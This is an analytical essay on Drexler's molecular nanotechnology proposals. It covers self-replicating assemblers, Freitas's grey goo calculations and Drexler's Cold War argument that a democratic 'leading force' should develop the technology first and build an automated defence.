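# Molecular nanotechnology, grey goo and active shields: an early argument for pre-empting a dangerous technology

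## Assemblers, replicators and the origin of the idea

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing in which machines the size of large molecules would build complex objects by placing other molecules precisely, under the control of a program. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described cheap abundance, spaceflight and the repair of living cells, but it also warned that some of the new machines would be able to copy themselves and could end life on Earth if they were misused or escaped control. Drexler expected companies and states to race to build them regardless of anyone's wishes. Rather than oppose building them, he wanted a trustworthy group to win the race and use its lead to set up an automated worldwide defence. As of 2026, nobody has built any of these machines.

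### Building by placing molecules

Chemists ordinarily make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting heat knock them together. Drexler illustrated the limits of this method with a large, lumpy molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can seldom replace one particular hydrogen, because nothing directs the small molecules tumbling in the liquid to that position. A machine that gripped the large molecule and pressed a small one against it at the right spot could do it easily. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reactive molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

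The Foresight Institute, an organisation that Drexler co-founded to promote the subject, describes the process through an imaginary factory tour in which atoms are magnified 40 million times, to about the size of fingertips. A conveyor belt carries a block of roughly a million atoms to a thick arm, which holds a tool loaded with a few more. The arm presses the tool to the block, and a chemical reaction transfers the atoms. The arm then draws the spent tool back through its hollow middle and receives a fresh one. Heat makes every part vibrate, so the designers made the arm short and thick, because a stiff arm strays less from its target. They estimated that it would perform about a million operations a second and thought that an error rate of one in a trillion was attainable. These are design figures from around 1990, and nobody has measured them on a working device.

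Drexler called a programmable machine of this kind an "assembler". In 1986 he claimed that assemblers would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern and so build almost anything that natural law allows, including more assemblers. He later drew back from the broadest reading of this claim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the technology, reports him as saying that his concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) uses a more modest definition, a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The modest version is enough for the argument about danger, because a machine that can make its own parts and a few useful products already raises the problem of copying.

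Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology has little to do with assemblers or replicators. According to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, a review article, the Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi first used the word in 1974, for processing materials by single atoms or molecules. Drexler used it for programmed molecular machinery, and his book made it famous. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that researchers already working on thin coatings, small particles, fine fibres and advanced transistors then found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. He was hardly neutral, since the new establishment had disowned him by then, but the technical distinction doesn't depend on his account. A coating may owe its properties to features a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, but its maker still produces it in bulk,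 without a machine that places the molecules, and the coating can't make more of itself.

### From von Neumann to *Nanosystems*

The theory of self-copying machines predates the idea of building them from molecules. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on the theory in 1948 and 1949 and published his first account of it in 1951. Burks (1969), who had edited von Neumann's book on the subject, explains the scheme in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*. An automaton floats on a lake among an unlimited number of loose switches, girders, artificial hands, cutters, welders and sensors. It carries a tape that holds a complete description of the automaton. It first uses the description as instructions, picking out the parts it needs as they drift past and building a second automaton. It then treats the description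 as data, copying it onto a new tape and attaching the tape to the second automaton, which can now do the same.

Using one description twice solves the old puzzle of how a machine could contain a plan of itself without also needing a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Cells do the same with DNA, which directs the building of the cell's machinery and is also copied by it. Von Neumann explained the logic of replication and biology provided working examples, but neither showed that engineers could build a replicator from materials of their own choosing. The parts in the lake are far above the level of atoms, and Burks considered the model suited to studying the control and organisation of self-reproduction, but not its chemistry. The lake also makes replication much easier by supplying every component ready-made.

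The physicist Richard Feynman brought atoms into the discussion in a talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) imagined an operator whose levers drive a set of mechanical hands at one-quarter scale. Those hands make tools and further hands at one-sixteenth scale, and the process continues at smaller scales, with precision improved at every level. He would make ten sets of hands at the first stage and have each hand produce ten smaller ones at the next, until he had "a billion tiny factories" that together used less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Ultimately, he considered arranging atoms one by one, and his contribution was the claim that he could see nothing in the principles of physics against it. His scheme does not involve open-ended copying, because each generation of hands builds something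 smaller than itself and the process must stop at some minimum size.

The reputation of Feynman's talk as the founding act of the field looks exaggerated. In *Apostolic Succession*, Toumey asked whether nanotechnology descends from it at all. According to the physicist Richard Jones's summary in *Was Feynman the founder of nanotechnology?*, Toumey questioned leading scientists, including Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, and they overwhelmingly denied any influence. The talk reached later readers mainly through Drexler, who came across it around 1980 and championed it.

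Drexler's first contribution was *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that proposed starting with the molecular machinery cells already contain. Engineers would design new proteins and combine them into machines able to hold and position reactive molecules. They would use these to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures where proteins fail. In 1981 nobody could predict how even a natural protein would fold, which was an obvious objection to the plan. Drexler replied that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably, while scientists want to understand all of them. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 usable designs would remain.

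That calculation shows that the designs exist, but not that anyone can find them. To find them, Drexler relied on better computers, chemical rules of thumb and trial and error. He turned out to be right about the first step, since by 2006 he could report that designing and making a new protein took weeks, but this doesn't show that he was right about the later ones. In the 1981 paper, he also remarks almost in passing that a fully automated molecular industry could bring the labour cost of its products close to zero, "including production of additional production equipment".

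That remark became central to *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler was lecturing on "replicating assemblers" by 1985. In the book, published the following year, he combined von Neumann's self-copying with the molecular arm and asked how the world would change if the combination worked. He expected such assemblers within ten to fifty years. He also expected their effects to be abrupt, because engineers could design products on computers years in advance and build them as soon as the first assemblers appeared.

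In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler added engineering analysis and switched to desktop-sized systems, because he had come to think that swarms of tiny self-copying machines were needlessly complex and inefficient. According to Open Philanthropy, he proposed systems that could place reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, carry out more than a million operations per second with each device, and make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Such a system was later called a nanofactory, a fixed machine of visible size in which molecular devices make small parts and pass them to larger devices that join them.

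### Why the machines had to copy themselves

At a million operations a second, a single fabricator is too slow to build objects of useful size. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a fabricator that adds one atom per operation places about 3 × 10^13 atoms in a year. If they are carbon atoms, they weigh about 0.6 nanograms. Chris Phoenix and Drexler, in a 2004 paper on safe manufacturing, gave the rounded figure of a nanogram a year. Phoenix (2003) wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one fabricator would need more than a billion years to make a gram.

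Useful output therefore needs enormous numbers of fabricators working at once. *Nanosystems* envisaged producing a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, which would take about 5 × 10^15 fabricators, each placing a million carbon atoms per second. Those fabricators must also be built atom by atom, and the natural tools for the job are other fabricators. The proposal included self-copying so that one very small machine could lead to enough machines to make products in quantities worth selling.

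Drexler worked through an example in 1986. He allowed about a million atoms for each assembler arm and 100 million for a simple mechanical computer, and with tape readers and chemical processors he reached a total below 150 million. He then assumed a billion atoms, to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second the whole device copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under seventeen minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions. If only the original machine did any building, it would make thirty-six copies in ten hours, and after a century the heap would amount to a visible speck. But each copy can build too. The number of machines then doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *n* doublings there are 2^*n* of them. Taking the machines to be carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10^-14 grams, and the total grows like this:

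| Time from the start | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 12 hours 47 minutes | 46 | 70 trillion | 1.4 grams |
| 15 hours 33 minutes | 56 | 72,000 trillion | 1.4 kilograms |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 74 million trillion | 1.5 tonnes |

The least certain figure in this calculation is the 1,000 seconds per copy. Drexler defended this speed by noting that some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second and that small limbs can move faster than large ones. But an enzyme repeats one reaction on one kind of molecule, while an assembler would have to change tools and positions as it worked. Even a large error in the figure would not change the conclusion. If each copy took a whole day, the replicators' total mass would still reach a tonne and a half after sixty-six days.

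Drexler's arithmetic leaves out the supply of raw materials. He said himself that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the replicators reached the planetary masses in his calculation. The possibility of runaway copying, which people came to call grey goo, depends on whether the replicators could find what they needed outside the bottle.

Phoenix argued that his nanofactory should be able to duplicate itself, so nanofactories could keep doubling in number just as free assemblers could. The difference is in what they depend on. A nanofactory is autoproductive, meaning that it can make its own parts, but only with instructions, feedstock and help from outside. A free-range replicator would copy itself in the open environment with none of these. Drexler had already seen the value of dependence in 1986, when he discussed large robotic factories that could copy most of themselves but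 needed ready-made computer chips. He observed that this need would help to keep them "on a firm leash".

### The proliferation argument

A safeguard of this sort restrains the machine but doesn't stop its owner from misusing it. Whoever held the first self-expanding factories could use them to make weapons as readily as rocket engines, and Drexler's case for acting early starts from that fact. The general form of the reasoning, here called the proliferation argument, is that a dangerous capability is coming because each step towards it brings benefits and rivals will keep taking those steps. If careful people abstain, the capability will still spread and eventually reach someone who misuses it. A responsible actor should therefore get it first and use it to stop the rest.

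Drexler claimed that the race would continue unless it was stopped by worldwide destruction or worldwide controls. Supporters of a ban could appeal to the second exception, so he had to give reasons for thinking that a ban would not work.

Forty years later, the argument raises two questions. The first is whether it was sound, given what a reader in 1986 could know about replicating machines, bans and defences. The second is what we can learn from the fact that molecular nanotechnology has not arrived about other arguments of the same form, especially the argument that someone must build a safe artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to stop unsafe ones.

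## Grey goo: what runaway replication would require

Grey goo is the scenario in which self-replicating machines loose in the environment convert the biosphere into copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. Drexler explained the name as a reminder that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass, not as a description of their colour or texture.

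The grey goo warning depends on what a replicator would need to keep copying itself outside Drexler's bottle of chemicals, and on how fast it could then spread.

### The parts of a free-range replicator

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group where Chris Phoenix was director of research, listed five capabilities that a runaway replicator would have to combine in one tiny device. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the list. The machine would need mobility, because a replicator that stays put must stop once it has used up its surroundings. It would need a thin shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light. Control would require a complete set of blueprints, like the tape in von Neumann's automaton, and a computer to read them. The machine's metabolism would break down whatever chemicals it met into simple feedstock. Its fabrication tools would then turn the feedstock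 into every part of a new machine, including another set of tools.

Metabolism looks like the hardest of these to engineer. An assembler arm works on identical molecules that arrive in a known position, whereas a leaf or a handful of soil contains thousands of kinds of molecule mixed together. Merkle made a related point in conference remarks that appear in the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a book that Drexler co-wrote in 1991. Bacteria have to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds for themselves, using elaborate, specialized enzymes. A factory supplied with ready-made parts saves time and energy by skipping that work.

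The replicator also needs power, which is why the scenario concerns the biosphere and not the whole planet. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and holds roughly 10 megajoules of recoverable chemical energy per kilogram. Ordinary rock is about 0.03 per cent carbon and holds almost no usable energy. A replicator built mainly of carbon could therefore get both material and energy from a forest, but little of either from rock.

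### Freitas's calculation

Freitas (2000) made the most detailed attempt to work out how fast this could happen, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He preferred the term "ecophagy", which means eating the ecology, to "grey goo". He first calculated how fast growth would be without obstacles, then added the obstacles.

He assumed a replicator of about 70 million atoms, with two assembler arms and a simple computer. It would weigh about 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms, close to the weight of the smallest cells that can live independently. The Earth, on his estimate, holds about 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, and its carbon would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators. If every new part goes to work as soon as it exists, the total mass follows

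M(t) = M(0) × e^(t/τ)

where τ is the time in which the mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76. The replicators therefore need 76 such steps, which is the same as 109 doublings. Freitas thought 100 seconds a reasonable minimum for τ, which gives about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it could start building, and took 100 seconds to build, the 109 doublings would take three hours.

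By this arithmetic, Drexler's "matter of days" was a cautious estimate. But the equation assumes that suitable chemicals are evenly mixed throughout the biosphere. Freitas went on to show how much the result would change under real conditions.

Replicators would have to travel to reach their food, and without powerful engines such small machines could move only about as fast as the wind, which Freitas put at 10 metres a second. From a single release site, they would need about a month to cover the globe. With a hundred evenly spaced sites they would need three days, and with ten thousand, six hours. An accidental leak from a laboratory would start at one site, and only someone who wanted the replicators to spread would release them at thousands.

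Replicators also need the right elements. The machine designs that Freitas examined contain between 3.7 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body, his stand-in for living matter, contains about 0.2 per cent. This shortage of sulphur could make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Even so, at 4,100 seconds for each of the 76 steps, the whole conversion would take less than four days. A designer might also choose materials that contain less of the scarce elements, so shortages are a weak protection.

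### How long is twenty months?

Waste heat is a more serious obstacle. Building replicators gives off heat, and the Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. In Freitas's model, the Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount at a surface temperature of 281 kelvin (8°C). Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface 4 degrees warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more. Replicators could therefore give off at most about 10^16 watts of heat without warming the Earth by more than 4 degrees.

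Freitas assumed that replication would release 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for molecular machinery not designed with efficiency as a priority. He concluded that replication that warmed the Earth by about 4 degrees would take about 20 months. He chose 4 degrees because he judged that climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately. Faster replication would produce more heat and be detected sooner.

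Freitas's paper is inconsistent about whether the 20 months cover the whole conversion or only the end of it. The matching entry in his table is 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months, which he labels the minimum time for the last doubling. Once heat limits the rate of replication, each doubling produces twice as much new machinery as the one before and so takes twice as long. The heat-limited doublings therefore take about twice as long in total as the last one alone. Freitas applied this factor of two to a hotter run, at 300 kelvin, where he turned the table's 10^7 seconds into a total of seven months. The same calculation for the 4-degree run would give 38 months.

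The energy figures indicate that the table's 19-month entry is mislabelled and gives the length of the whole run. At 10^16 watts, the Earth would shed about 5 × 10^23 joules in that time. That is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on the planet, although the last doubling would convert only half of that matter. This still overstates the heat, because Drexler's estimate was per kilogram of finished product, and only 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of the biomass would become product. If only the finished replicators count, the whole run takes between four and five months.

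The choice of 100 megajoules matters more than this bookkeeping. The following times apply to a complete run that warms the Earth by 4 degrees:

| Heat released per kilogram | If every kilogram of biomass counts | If only finished replicators count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ (Freitas's assumption) | 19 months | 4 to 5 months |
| 38 MJ (roughly what living things use to fix a kilogram of carbon) | 7 months | 8 weeks |
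| 10 MJ | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.1 MJ (Drexler's theoretical minimum) | 14 hours | 3 hours |

Freitas knew of no design that could approach the bottom row, and he argued that early machines were unlikely to do much better than enzymes, which evolution has been refining for billions of years. His guess seems reasonable, but nobody has built such machines. The machine's other properties, including its size, copying time and ability to digest anything alive, are also assumptions. Only the figures for sunlight, biomass and the elements in biomass are estimates of things that exist.

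The wasteful replicators in the top row would also run out of fuel long before they had processed everything. Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, only a fifth of the heat in the 19-month version, so they would need sunlight to supply the rest. Freitas accepted that chemical energy alone might not be enough to finish the conversion. In a separate calculation, he found that solar-powered replicators covering all the land on Earth would need about 2.6 years to build a mass equal to today's biomass. By either calculation, conversion by machines of this efficiency would take months or years.

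A conversion in days is still theoretically possible if the Earth gets hot enough. At 100 megajoules per kilogram and a surface temperature of 100°C, where water boils, the conversion would take about two weeks if all the biomass counts and about four days if only the replicators do. People would notice such heat, so the heat limit serves mainly as a warning, and it protects life only if someone is ready to respond. The warning would not come at the start, because in the 300-kelvin run the replicators reach a mass of 50 million tonnes before heat slows them down. They would reach that mass in under two hours if their numbers could grow freely until then.

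Replicators could avoid detection by thermal monitoring if they spread slowly enough, but plants would then have time to grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. The process would also take many years, and people could still find the machines by sampling soil, air and water.

The reassuring conclusion is weakest for a variant Freitas called "gray dust". These replicators would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have absorbed as heat. They could darken the sky after using only about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere. If people first noticed them when they blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, they would block nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors could find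 them at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but at his copying rate that would leave only about fourteen hours. He left out the time they would need to spread around the world, so his figures fit an attack from many places better than a leak from one. He also conceded that a machine made almost entirely of the elements in air would be very difficult to build. His abstract claims that every scenario he examined appears to allow early detection, but by his figures, detecting gray dust early would give only hours of warning.

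### The 2004 revision

Freitas had assumed that a runaway replicator existed. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that no one would need to build one for efficient manufacturing. Factories need only be autoproductive. According to the abstract, which Freitas and Merkle quote, they would not have to travel, live off natural materials or mutate step by step. A dangerous replicator would need extra abilities, which would make a factory more expensive and harder to build without improving its manufacturing.

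Two press releases accompanied the paper: *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) from the Institute of Physics, whose journal published it, and *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) from the Foresight Institute. In the first, Phoenix says that runaway replication could only come from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident". He considers another risk far more serious, that convenient, large-scale manufacturing could produce powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities and lead to an arms race or a war.

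The argument was at least thirteen years old, though readers of the headlines could easily have concluded that Drexler had just changed his mind. The Foresight Institute chapter of 1991 had already called abuse, not accidents, the chief danger. It discussed a popular story in which someone builds a bacterium-sized omnivorous replicator with a timer to shut it off, and the timer fails. The chapter compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting a safety catch, since the mistake is installing the dynamite. An ordinary industrial replicator would be more like a car, which can crash or explode by accident but can't accidentally gain the ability to refuel itself from tree sap.

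Drexler regretted how he had introduced the danger. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article from the same month as the paper, Drexler (2004) said he would now choose "a less appealingly alliterative term than 'grey goo'". He thought the scenario would have had a lower profile under the name "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had started earlier to describe desktop factories, bulky machines with a fan and small rubber feet, instead of swarms of tiny assemblers. He didn't regret raising the risk, because he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. But he complained that the popular image had led scientists in other fields to deny his original ideas to distance themselves from it.

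Drexler had an interest in calming the fear of grey goo, which had damaged his cause. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on his credibility, since a designer who wants a cheap and reliable factory has good reasons to leave out equipment for breaking down natural materials. The claim that nobody would build a dangerous replicator is much weaker. Freitas and Merkle objected that machines that are undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary may still be possible, and that someone may still build them. Phoenix and Drexler themselves wanted to prohibit building anything of the kind, which would be pointless if lack of incentive were enough protection.

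### Four cases

The distinction between free-range and autoproductive systems carries most of the 2004 argument, and some familiar examples show how far it can go.

Bacteria prove that a free-range replicator can exist at this scale, since they have all five capabilities on the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list. But they digest only certain kinds of matter and need suitable temperatures and acidity. No bacterium has consumed the biosphere in billions of years, which is somewhat reassuring. However, evolution has explored only the materials that cells can make, and an engineer might be able to use others.

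A blacksmith's tools, by contrast, are autoproductive. A smith with a hammer, an anvil and a forge can make more hammers and tongs to equip another smith, and in principle the number of smithies can double again and again. But they can't spread on their own, because the tools need iron, charcoal and a skilled smith, none of which they can produce. A smith can still use them to make weapons such as swords.

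Like the smithy, the desktop nanofactory needs outside help. Its feedstock has to arrive in purified form, and the Institute of Physics release compares an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb out of its socket. No single device inside needs to be able to copy itself, although, as Freitas and Merkle explain, the devices can together duplicate the whole factory. The factory needs much less help than the smithy because a computer file replaces the smith's years of training. An owner could also connect it to solar panels and to equipment that made feedstock from air, and each addition would bring it closer to a free-range system. More importantly, a sufficiently versatile factory could make the parts of a free-range replicator if someone gave it the design, so even a factory that is harmless when left alone can be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

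The Morris worm shows that a deliberately built replicator can still cause an accident. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had included a check to prevent repeated infections, but he made the program ignore it one time in seven so that administrators could not easily use the check to block the program. He misjudged how the program would spread, and copies piled up until thousands of computers slowed or stopped. Phoenix's statement that creating a replicator would be a deliberate and difficult process does not rule out an accident after a hobbyist or a weapons laboratory has made one.

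The worm also spread without being able to infect every kind of computer, because many ran the same software. Freitas saw a physical counterpart in tyre rubber and road asphalt, which are rich in energy, fairly uniform and constantly in contact with moving vehicles. He thought the highest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that lived on a material like this. They would not need to digest everything alive, which is the hardest part of the engineering. They could not consume the biosphere, since all the world's road asphalt amounts to about 0.6 per cent of the biosphere's mass, but they could do enormous damage.

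### The danger that remained

Two deliberate dangers remain once accidental grey goo is set aside. States or other groups could use nanofactories to make ordinary weapons in huge numbers, and somebody could design a destructive replicator on purpose. The 1991 chapter warned that a working weapon could go from prototype to mass production in days. It also predicted that if anyone were free to build anything, someone, "if only out of sheer spite", would eventually make a dangerous replicator and release it.

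A deliberate attacker would also avoid some of Freitas's limits. Freitas described a two-phase attack in which the machines first multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. Destruction requires far less machinery than conversion. On his figures, devices amounting to 0.06 per cent of a person's weight, or about 42 grams, could kill that person in one second. Neither the carbon supply nor the heat of building 10^15 kilograms of replicators would constrain such an attack.

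It is harder to say whether anyone would want to create grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in it, but worried about blackmail and irresponsible hobbyists. It noted that skilled programmers often publish the code for computer viruses without releasing them, and that less skilled people then release them. If replicator designs circulated in the same way, some people could release a replicator they lacked the skill to design. The 1991 chapter gave less weight to terrorism, noting that terrorists had not yet used nerve gas to destroy a city or made a credible threat to do so. Four years later, the Aum Shinrikyo sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The attack showed that a group willing to kill indiscriminately could obtain such a weapon, although it killed far fewer people than the sect's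 resources might have suggested.

Drexler's case for pre-emption assumes only that a dangerous capability will reach someone who misuses it, out of spite or in war. It doesn't depend on a laboratory accident. Accidents fit the argument badly, because who builds the machines first matters much less when the danger is accident than when it is misuse. If careful people could destroy the world by mistake, every additional project would add to the danger, including the trustworthy one, and a race would give all of them a reason to cut corners. The risk of accidents is therefore a better argument for nobody building the machines than for the right people building them first.

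But setting accidents aside also makes the argument less extreme. Non-replicating weapons threaten a terrible arms race, which states can try to manage through deterrence and inspection. Only a deliberately built replicator would let one small group threaten all life, so most of the case for a permanent worldwide defence has to rest on that possibility. The same possibility would also justify an agreement that nobody should develop the technology, if such an agreement could hold.

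## Why Drexler rejected a ban and wanted the democracies to lead

Drexler made his case for building assemblers first in two chapters of *Engines of Creation*, one on dangers and technical precautions and one on political strategy. He wrote during the Cold War, so by "the democracies" he meant the United States and its allies, and the rival he had in mind was the Soviet Union. He did not number his steps, but they come to this:

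1. Someone will build assemblers, because each small step towards them brings medical, military and economic benefits.
2. Dangerous replicators will be simpler to design than defences against them, so the danger will come before the defence.
3. Containment and secrecy can buy time, but they can't keep the technology from other groups for ever.
4. Attempts to suppress the technology will fail, and a partial success would help a worse government to get it first.
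5. A balance of power between rivals with assemblers would be unstable.
6. Whoever develops assemblers first will gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage.
7. The cooperating democracies should therefore keep their lead in technology and use it to build an automated defence.

Drexler called the first developer the "leading force". He expected a government or an alliance to control it, because assemblers would matter so much in war. He assumed that some leading force would emerge, and worried that it might be an oppressive state. Totalitarian governments had killed millions of their own citizens even while they needed them as workers. With assemblers and advanced AI, such a government would no longer need workers. He therefore judged every alternative partly by who would take the lead if it succeeded.

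### Ways to stop the technology

The simplest option is personal restraint, in which individual scientists refuse to do research that leads towards assemblers. Drexler argued that other scientists would continue the research.

Drexler was harsher about local bans, meaning laws against the research in a city, a country or an alliance. He argued that campaigners can win such laws only where the people hold power, so their greatest possible success would take the democracies out of the race and leave a more repressive state in the lead. He thought unilateral nuclear disarmament made some sense, because nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't occupy or govern it, so a disarmed population could still resist an invader. But he thought no resistance would work against a state with assemblers, which could rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis". He also expected campaigns for local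 bans to waste activists' energy and alienate researchers who shared their worries.

A verified worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he concluded that it would be "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which negotiators can specify and inspectors can look for. Biochemistry, by contrast, leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps, with no natural place to stop. And because replicators are microscopic, inspectors could never rule out that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was close to a breakthrough.

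Defining what a ban would cover now looks easier than it did in 1986. A treaty could leave biochemistry alone and prohibit free-range replicators, which have no legitimate industrial use, or it could prohibit programmable machines that make their own parts. Diplomats would argue about borderline cases, as they do with chemical weapons, but they would have a definition to work from.

The difficulty of verifying a ban is the stronger objection, and the history of biological weapons supports it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspection system, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. However, building microscopic machines could still take a large project. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in a 1997 conference paper called *Nanotechnology and International Security*, expected a serious effort to cost billions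 of dollars and thought it foolish to expect a small team to succeed soon. If he was right, inspectors would at first be looking for something the size of a weapons programme, and lone hackers would become a problem only much later, after others had made the tools cheap. A ban that eventually failed might therefore hold for decades.

Governments could also try to suppress the technology by force. Drexler thought that threats alone would fail for the same reason as inspections, so one power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals. In a note he considered having the conqueror control only the research laboratories, but judged that this would take about as much coercion as full conquest. The conqueror would then have to give up the technology itself and watch the whole world for ever. If its attention lapsed, somebody would develop replicators in secret, and nobody would have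 been working openly on a defence.

### Ways to live with rivals

Drexler thought suppression futile, so he considered the opposite, an all-out effort by the democracies alone to develop the technology. He doubted that they could keep it secret, because it would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet analysts would hear of a hidden military programme and suspect a decisive weapon, perhaps programmable germs, and their leaders might attack while they still could. Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to stay ahead without frightening anyone.

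A balance of power had kept a measure of peace between the superpowers for four decades. The balance survived because a country could fall several years behind in technology and still defend itself. Drexler wrote that with fast replicators, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

That day comes from his own figures. An assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds goes through 86 doublings in just under twenty-four hours. If nothing ran short, one assembler would grow into about 1.5 million tonnes of machinery while a rival who started a day later still had a single machine. But raw materials and energy would run short, and the gap is this large only at the very beginning. Two countries that each owned thousands of tonnes of molecular factories would soon reach those limits, and a day's delay would then matter much less. The machinery would also have to include weapons that worked the first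 time, built from designs nobody had been able to test. And a country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines could retaliate against a neighbour that was a day ahead. Drexler had good reason to call the balance fragile, but he did not show that a short lag would usually be fatal.

The last alternative Drexler considered, with some sympathy, was for the democracies and the Soviet bloc to develop the technology together. He observed that in arms control each side tries to hinder the other and twist the wording, while engineers on a joint project share a goal and a technical language. The superpowers had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Inspectors verifying an arms treaty on assemblers would also have to work so closely inside each other's laboratories that the two sides might as well cooperate.

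But Drexler thought cooperation would leave both sides with terrible weapons and no shield. He compared the two sides to gunmen with weapons drawn, whose power is balanced even though whoever shoots first wins. Cooperation between two blocs would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

This is an objection to cooperating without a defence, and it doesn't rule out rivals building the defence together. Drexler suggested inviting the Soviet Union to take part, and in his notes he explained how this could work without either side handing over its secrets. A partner needs to know what a defensive device can't do, and perhaps what it can do, but not how to make one. Inspecting a declared device is also far easier than proving that no undeclared laboratory exists anywhere, so his doubts about verifying a ban don't apply here. His reasons for wanting a defence don't explain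 why one side should own it, yet his final strategy treats Soviet participation as an optional reassurance, and he thought the democracies could probably manage without it.

### Buying time

Drexler expected a period when dangerous replicators could be built but no defence against them existed. He thought a defence would itself need assemblers, and would be harder to design than a replicator, just as an immune system would be harder to design than a bacterium. He concluded that even vigorous preparation could not prevent "a time of danger", during which the leading force would have to contain the technology while it worked on the defence.

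Drexler worried more about theft, and about rivals developing their own assemblers, than about accidents. Researchers could guard against accidents by working behind several walls or in space, and by designing replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies or needed a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. He proposed three measures against theft and rival development.

The leading force would first give people most of what they wanted from the technology by distributing limited assemblers. These could make houses, computers or medicines, but nothing outside their programs. They would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all, and their owners would lack the tools to reprogram them. Drexler hoped this abundance would leave other groups with little reason to steal or invent an unrestricted assembler.

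Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler described a sealed laboratory for them, about the size of a thumb. The user would plug it into a computer and move a simulated assembler arm on the screen while a real arm inside copied its movements. The working space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors would surround it, along with a shell of diamond composite and an explosive charge the size of a peppercorn. If anyone tried to break in, the charge would destroy the contents with heat. Only information could leave the laboratory. People could invent whatever they liked, and after a public safety review the leading force would program limited assemblers to make the inventions that passed.

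Finally, the leading force would hide how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected engineers to build them with protein machines that would become obsolete almost at once. If separate teams made separate parts and nobody kept the designs, the leading force could keep using its better machines, while everyone else would have to work out how to build the first assemblers themselves.

These measures partly work against each other. A sealed laboratory lets out information, which is what a rival without assemblers needs. Drexler admitted in his notes that people might use the laboratories to design machines that could be built with ordinary tools and could then make assemblers. He was also willing to let people test "voracious" replicators inside them, so designs for such replicators would exist in the outside world, where somebody with an unrestricted assembler could build them. He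 conceded that secrecy was a stopgap, because the methods behind the first designs would be harder to hide than the designs.

Drexler acknowledged that the whole package of measures would only delay the technology's development. He thought the desire for power would drive independent efforts until one succeeded, and that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could prevent this indefinitely. He considered such policing about as dangerous as the technology itself if anything like a modern government carried it out.

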